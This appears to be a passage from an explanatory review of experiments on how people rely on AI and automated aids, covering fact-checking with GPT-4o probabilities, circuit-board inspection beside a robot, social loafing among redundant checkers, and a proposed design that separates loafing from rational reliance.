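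The main estimates for all three experiments also reintroduce some hindsight. Each question or review has its own text, so there is no large set of identical cases for estimating the odds. Guo and colleagues' main method treats the experiment's data as the complete truth, so the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the answer to every question. On the insurer's disputed claims, such a decision-maker would get all 200 right and follow the AI on only the 136 where it was correct. The rational checker from the start of this section would then seem to over-rely on the AI and fall 40 decisions short.

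Guo and colleagues describe this benchmark as an upper bound. As a check, they grouped similar cases and worked out the best choice for each group, which gives a lower bound, and they report that their conclusions held. The size of the discrimination losses is still uncertain, because some of what looks like poor judgement in the main estimates may have been unavoidable.

The framework also takes the person's first judgement as given, however careless. Suppose a checker tosses a coin for each first judgement and then always follows the AI. If the AI does better than chance on every kind of claim, this checker matches the benchmark perfectly, because a coin toss gives no reason to overrule the AI. An employer who wanted an independent opinion would not get one. The ideal decision-maker also takes in every detail of a case without effort, which real people can't do. The two losses therefore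 describe how well people use the evidence they have, but not whether they should have collected more.

Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include a separate first judgement. Asking for one can change people's behaviour, since they may stick to their first answer.

### Less checking and too little reliance

Guo and colleagues suggest that future research could divide discrimination loss further, because people can misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) examines both mistakes in an online fact-checking experiment that also measured effort.

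In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement, they saw a probability that it was true, produced by OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% were true, and they explained this to participants. Participants could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20.

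Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But the similar averages hide large differences between statements. If x is the AI's probability that a statement is true, someone who simply follows the AI is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

When x was 50%, following the AI was no better than tossing a coin, and people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

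People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when x was 50%. Lack of effort alone can't explain their poor results, because someone who made no effort and copied the AI would have scored max(x, 1 − x). People did worse than that, so they must have overruled the AI when they shouldn't have. Like the half-sized criterion shifts in the dot experiments, this is a sign of too little reliance.

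The reduction in effort was sensible, and perhaps too small. A well-calibrated AI makes almost no errors when it is certain, yet people still spent about 60% as long on the statements it was certain about as on those it was most uncertain about.

### Too much confidence in one's own evidence

People may have overruled the AI because they undervalued its information or overvalued their own. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. This overconfidence was especially strong among people who said they hadn't used outside sources.

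Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, in a simple model where the correct weight for both is 1. Suppose half of all statements are true, the AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and a person's own evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1. The correct combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour of "true". With the weights people used, the odds are 4^0.8 to 3^1.6, or about 3.0 to 5.8, so they would answer "false". Correcting only the weight on the AI's evidence would change the odds to 4 to 5.8, which still favours "false", while correcting only the weight on their own evidence would make the odds about even.

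The researchers' fuller analysis supports the same conclusion. Correcting people's overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The opposite seems to be true of professional radiologists, who gave an AI's evidence far too little weight in an earlier study but didn't overrate their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves.

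They also estimated that an ideal decision-maker could reach 75.3% accuracy by combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities. People averaged 73.3% across both stages of the experiment, the same as the AI alone. In Guo and colleagues' terms, people gained almost nothing over the baseline, out of a possible two percentage points.

### What the lost effort cost

In a second stage in September 2024, new participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two sets of judgments to estimate how the change in effort affected people's own evidence. The last column below shows the change in how often that evidence alone would have led to the right answer.

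| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time when people see it | Change in accuracy of people's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −2.7 points |
| 25–75% | −1.0 seconds | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −0.3 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −0.1 points |

Only the 2.7-point drop is clearly more than chance. People cut their time most on statements the AI rated as probably true, and this did almost no measurable harm to their evidence. Overall, the typical error in that evidence rose by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

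These estimates assume that time spent, clicks on a search link and reported use of outside sources capture every way seeing the AI's probability affected the search for evidence. If people also read less attentively in the same amount of time, the true loss would be larger.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

In the first stage, people did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure, so the researchers designed a division of labour. The AI would decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people would decide the rest. The second stage compared this with four other arrangements. The times are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided alone counted as zero.

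| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
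| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the statements raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people the AI's probability for everything, and it cut their time by more than half. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so the human judgements helped. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no clear difference. Most of the benefit came from giving people the right statements to judge, much as in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

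People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision after seeing its probability, and responded as they had in 2024, the predicted accuracy would be only 83.0%. With the best division of statements between people and the model, people would decide 13.9% of them and accuracy would be 86.7%. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the reference answers contain mistakes. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the model disagreed with the reference answer and found the reference answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

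The experiment shows that people can check less and still rely on an AI too little. A manager who saw only the 40% drop in time spent might think people were trusting the AI too much and tell them to be more sceptical. That advice would have made their answers worse on the statements where they had saved the most time.

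## What an experiment must show to call it loafing

The online fact-checkers spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, and this did almost no measurable harm to their own evidence. The circuit-board inspectors in *Lean back or lean in?*, by contrast, searched for as long as people working alone but missed more defects. The researchers were looking for loafing and expected it to show up as a drop in effort, so the fall in performance had no obvious cause.

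### The circuit boards in detail

The 42 participants were students aged 22 to 30. Each searched 320 images of circuit boards, in four blocks of 80 with 24 defects per block. The images were blurry, and people used the mouse to move a small square that sharpened one part at a time. This let the computer record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks but missed five of the 24 in the last.

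People uncovered about 90% of each board with or without the robot. They sped up from about 19 seconds per board to about 11, with no clear difference between the groups. Both groups also gave similar answers about how hard they had tried and how responsible they felt. But people working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five defects it missed, while people working alone found 4.23.

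The evidence for that difference is fairly weak. The reported p-value of .029 must come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .06. The printed Z of −1.83 doesn't quite fit, whereas −1.89 would match both the p-value and the effect size. The researchers had predicted fewer detections with the robot, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the result is borderline. People also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one about working with robots and one about visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start.

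The finding that effort was equal is also incomplete, because the statistical tests of search time and area left out the fourth block, the only one in which people could miss a defect that the robot had missed.

The averages may hide large differences between people. If everyone working with the robot had been equally likely (66%) to spot each defect, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 1.06. It was actually 1.59, so some people probably found nearly all five defects and others very few. Most of the drop could come from a minority who had largely stopped paying attention.

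The researchers don't report false alarms, so nobody can work out from the paper whether people lost sensitivity (d′) or became stricter (c). Their data are public, and if the files include every mark people placed, someone could still calculate both.

### What 72 correct marks justify

Suppose a participant begins with no idea how often the robot misses a defect, so that every miss rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. After the robot has marked n defects and missed none, Bayes' rule gives an expected miss rate of

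1/(n + 2)

After 72 correct marks, the estimated chance that the robot will miss a given defect is 1/74, or 1.4%. If the last block has 24 defects like the others, the participant should expect the robot to leave about 0.3 of them unmarked, while a person working alone has all 24 to find. On the same assumptions, the chance that the robot would miss five or more of the 24 was about one in 1,500.

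Real participants had slightly less to go on. Nobody told them the marks were complete, so they could learn this only by searching for unmarked defects and finding none. Someone who spots 80% of defects should expect about 0.4 unmarked ones in the last block instead of 0.3. The instructions also said they would need to find defects the robot had missed, which suggests there were some. Even so, it would have been strange to expect as many as five.

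For a checker with a d′ of 2, the change in the odds from 24 defects to 0.3 should raise the ideal criterion by about 2.2. A rise of only 0.6 would lower the hit rate from 85% to 66%. So people could have missed the extra defects just by becoming stricter, even if they moved less than a third of the way to the ideal. The calculation assumes that a miss was as serious, compared with a false alarm, in both groups. The experiment did not specify how much either error mattered, and participants received course credit, so we can't say how strict they should have been.

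The design also changed two things at once, because the people who worked with a robot had far fewer defects left to find. Another group could have worked alone on boards with equally few unmarked defects. If those people had also found about two-thirds of the last five, the robot's presence would not explain the result.

### Looking without taking in

The researchers suggest another explanation, that people kept up the routine of uncovering each board but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this with an experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Some participants opened all the information they needed to catch an automated aid's mistake, but missed the mistake and afterwards had no idea what the information had been. Sarter and colleagues (2007) similarly found that most airline pilots in their study looked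 at the display of the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

This would explain why search time and area stayed the same while detection fell, and it would show up as lower sensitivity. But it only describes how people missed the defects, not why they took in less. They may have stopped caring because the robot was doing most of the work, which would be loafing. Or their attention may have faded after more than an hour of finding nothing, however much they cared. They could also have sensibly decided to concentrate less, although it would be odd to do that and still spend 11 seconds on every board.

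A later experiment did count false alarms. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had 57 people search for the letter E among Fs, hidden in visual noise like that of a mammogram. Some worked alone, while others believed they were inspecting the images before or after another person. Those who went second saw marks that were supposedly their partner's but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for three blocks. The fourth block had no marks, which left nine targets unmarked.

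| | Alone | First of two | Second of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked targets found in the last block, of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

People in second place found nearly as many targets as people working alone and raised significantly fewer false alarms. If each image counts as one chance for a false alarm, d′ is about 2.6 and c about 1.7 for people in second place, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for people alone. These figures are rough because the hits come from the last block and the false alarms from all four, but they give no sign of lost sensitivity. Cymek also thinks the people in second place had become more conservative. In the last block they uncovered slightly more of each image, probably because they noticed that their partner had begun to miss things, while the other groups uncovered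 less.

This doesn't refute the robot experiment, because with only 19 people per group and targets so hard that everyone missed most of them, Cymek could easily have overlooked a moderate drop in hits. The result does show how much the false alarms matter, since someone who saw only that people in second place spent the least time per image might have called them loafers.

### Partners and expected feedback

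In other experiments by the same research group, effort is easier to see because people have to click to open the information they check. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals and changed coolant by hand, while an automated system diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a person had to open two readings. People working alone did this for about 112 chambers, while people who believed a partner beside them was monitoring the same system did it for about 85. Those who believed they had a partner also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked more.

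People who check less when they have a partner may not be loafing, because the partner makes each check less useful. If the partner verifies 78% of the diagnoses, as people working alone did, my check matters only for the 22% the partner skips. Its expected benefit is then less than a quarter of what it would be if I worked alone, so even a person who cared only about the safety of the plant would have good reason to check less.

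*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) removed this ambiguity by adding another group of pairs. Its participants also monitored automation while doing other tasks. Some pairs believed that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's performance, while others expected feedback on their individual performance afterward. People in the pairs without individual feedback made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer automation failures. Even with both partners' results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. People in pairs that expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

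The important comparison is between the pairs that expected feedback and the pairs that didn't. The automation was equally reliable for both, and people had the same other work to do. The feedback would come only at the end, so nobody could use it to learn how often the automation failed. Someone who was already checking as much as the risks and effort justified had no reason to check more, and had a reason to check less if they assumed their partner also expected feedback and would be more careful. People who expected feedback checked more, so at least part of the earlier drop in checking must have come from motivation.

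But the promise of feedback may also have given participants a personal reason to check, because a poor score is embarrassing. Without feedback, missing a failure had almost no consequences for them. Someone who considered only their own interests would therefore check little without feedback and a lot with it. This behavior still counts as loafing, because it reflects the same conflict as the one between the insurer and its checker, with embarrassment in place of a reprimand.

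The feedback effect also doesn't show how much checking was right. The pairs without feedback may have checked too little, or people who expected a score may have checked more than the plant needed and neglected the coolant. To decide between these, we would need to know how much harm each missed failure and each late coolant change does.

### What second checkers do with the time they save

In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiment on chemical quality control, the second checkers could see a nearly perfect partner's decisions and also had a separate task that was theirs alone. According to Cymek's later summary, they checked less but didn't put the saved effort into that task. If they had checked less because their attention was more useful elsewhere, we would expect the separate task to have benefited. They may have preferred to rest, which has some value, but the result fits loafing better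 than a careful reallocation of effort.

In a companion experiment, neither partner could see the other's decisions, and neither reduced their checking. So sharing a task and having only the joint result evaluated wasn't enough to make people slack off. They seem to have needed evidence that the partner was good.

Conte and Jacobs found much the same in *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), where people checked a document for errors. Those who worked after a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but those who worked after a less reliable one did not. In a study by Bertović, telling people that their partner was very experienced made no difference when the partner then found only 66% of the flaws. People seem to judge a partner by the results they see.

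Loafing and rational reliance both predict that people will check less when their partner is more reliable, so an experiment that varies only the partner's reliability can't tell the two apart, however large the effect.

### A design that could tell them apart

An experiment must vary the AI's reliability and the checker's accountability separately. Suppose an AI inspects circuit boards and leaves defects on a constant 10% of them for some checkers and 5% for others. At each rate, some checkers know that a supervisor will see which defects each person missed, while for the others, nobody will see more than the group's total. In every group, each missed defect takes $2 from a shared bonus. A second screen offers a simple task that pays half a cent per second, so the checker's time has a known price.

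We can now use the formula for the best checking time to set a benchmark. People working alone in the robot experiment found about 80% of the defects, at roughly 11 seconds per board once they had practised, which fits an α of about 0.15 per second. If we ignore false alarms for the moment, the best time is 11.9 seconds per board when 10% still have a defect and 7.3 seconds when 5% do. An ideal checker's hit rate would then fall from 83% to 67%, a drop almost exactly as large as the difference between the two groups in the robot experiment.

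The table shows how long three kinds of checker would spend on each board. The loafer counts only half of the $2 loss when nobody can see who missed the defect. The misinformed checker counts the whole loss but believes the AI errs half as often as it does.

| Boards with a defect left | Who sees individual misses | Rational checker | Loafer | Misinformed checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Supervisor | 11.9 s | 11.9 s | 7.3 s |
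| 10% | Nobody | 11.9 s | 7.3 s | 7.3 s |
| 5% | Supervisor | 7.3 s | 7.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 5% | Nobody | 7.3 s | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |

All three check less when the AI is better. When nobody is watching, the loafer and the misinformed checker behave identically, because halving the loss and halving the error rate have the same effect in the formula. Only the loafer works harder when the supervisor can see the results. The experimenter should tell some people the true error rate and ask the others for their best guess, because learning the rate would change only the misinformed checker's behavior.

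Comparing effort with the target matters because accountability can also make people check too much. Someone who dreads a bad score as if every miss cost $4 would spend 16.6 seconds on a board where the target is 11.9 seconds. If people spent 12 seconds on that board unobserved and 17 seconds observed, they would have responded strongly to being watched without ever having loafed.

People can look at a board without taking anything in, and search time won't show this. The experimenter could test for it by showing some boards for a fixed number of seconds and counting the defects people catch. If they catch fewer beside the AI, they are taking in less per second, unless they have only become stricter about what to call a defect. In that case, they would also raise fewer false alarms. If inattentive people recover when a supervisor is watching, the problem was probably motivation. If neither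 a supervisor nor better pay helps, it was more likely fatigue or monotony.

The experiment also needs to penalise false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, in setting up its mathematical model of checking, that a person who rejects everything will detect every error. Charging people for each retest would prevent this strategy, but the target would then have to include the best criterion as well as the best time. Asking how confident people are about each board would help separate sensitivity from strictness when there are few errors to analyse.

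The experiment would need about 240 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of accountability, using a two-sided test and five defects per person. This assumes that the drop in detection is as large as in the robot experiment and that accountability removes it completely. Small studies tend to overestimate effects, so the real number is probably higher. Search time is easier to measure because every board provides data, but it can't replace the count of defects found.

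### Planting errors changes the task

The experimenter has to plant the AI's errors to know how many there are, and planted errors can change how people judge. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 290 people on a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants decided whether pictures showed cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images were test items, and people learned the right answer after each one. The share of cancerous images among the rest was always 20%.

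When the share of cancerous cells among the test items rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but also raised more false alarms there. If a company made the same change, its checkers would seem more alert, but they would mostly be more inclined to flag items.

Some of that shift was reasonable, because the extra positives among the test items raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 30%, and people couldn't tell which images were tests until after they had answered. In the circuit-board design, the planted errors are the only ones the AI makes, so a stated rate of 5% is true. In a real factory, planted errors are added to the AI's own, so the target has to include both.

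### Human and AI partners of equal quality

An experiment testing whether people loaf more beside a machine than beside a person must make both partners equally good. It can show everyone the same scripted marks and change only who participants are told made them. People who rely on a partner rationally should put in the same effort in both cases, provided they believe the two are equally reliable. Loafing would lead to less effort beside the machine if people worry less about letting a machine down.

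*Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020) compared a human partner with a robot. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls. Their output was the same in every condition, but they reported the least effort when they shared the task with the robot. They reported this even though they thought the robot performed worse than the human partner, which would normally be a reason to work harder. However, the two partners weren't equivalent.

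Telling participants that human and AI partners are equivalent may not convince them. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, people made diagnoses with advice from humans or AIs that the researchers presented as equally valid. People still weighted the two kinds of advice differently, and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have thought the human advice was more accurate. An experimenter should therefore ask participants how often they think each partner errs.

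People may feel no less responsible beside an AI than beside another person. In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people rated their own responsibility in a case of discrimination in bank lending. The average was 47.8 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI, and 40.8 when it was another person. The difference is small, and feeling more responsible doesn't necessarily mean working harder. But if people do feel more responsible beside an AI, they might loaf less with one than with an equally reliable colleague.

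### Recent experiments that come close

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, kept the AI the same and changed how they paid people. They begin with a rule for when a person should accept the AI's answer without working on the problem:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − λ/(γ + β)

Here λ is the effort of solving the problem, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is worth 1p, a right answer earns 6p and there is no penalty, the person should accept the AI's answer even when it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance. It is rational reliance if only the 6p depends on the answer, but not if a patient's health does too.

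They then had 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI's advice and a five-minute limit. One group earned 6p for each right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. The last group earned 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI was unsure.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% |
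| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

How much people deferred to the AI clearly depended on what they were paid to do. But people who could earn a bonus on any image often chose to "solve" it and then gave the AI's answer, at a rate of 45% compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some had surely reached the same answer on their own, but others admitted doing it for the money. An experimenter who measured effort only by how often people chose to work independently would have badly overestimated it.

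The experiment doesn't test for loafing, because everyone was paid for their own answers and nobody could hide in a group. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes a study that varies accountability directly. In a content-moderation task with 400 people, the AI was either a "tool" or a "teammate", and accountability was either low or high. This design can show whether accountability changes effort, and whether it matters more when people think of the AI as a colleague. The study doesn't vary the AI's reliability, though, so it can't show whether the same people would also adjust to a change in its error rate.

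In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people wrote code with an AI's help. Those who worked with a human partner, especially one who could see their exchanges with the AI, felt more responsible for understanding its suggestions and used less of its code. One participant said that knowing her partner could see her prompts made her more careful. Accountability may explain these results, but a partner can also contribute ideas that make the AI less necessary, and using less AI code doesn't show that people checked it better.

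The largest of these experiments varied the quality of the AI's work separately from the effort of correcting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some people had to supply the correct figure whenever they reported an error, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy.

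People who had to supply corrections made fewer of them and accepted more wrong figures. Both explanations allow for this, since a loafer and a rational checker would each report less when reporting takes more work. The bonus had no consistent effect, which counts slightly against both explanations, though it may have been too small to matter. People's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey, best predicted their performance. Sceptical people caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They may have expected more errors to begin with, so some of the apparent difference in diligence could come from different beliefs about the AI.
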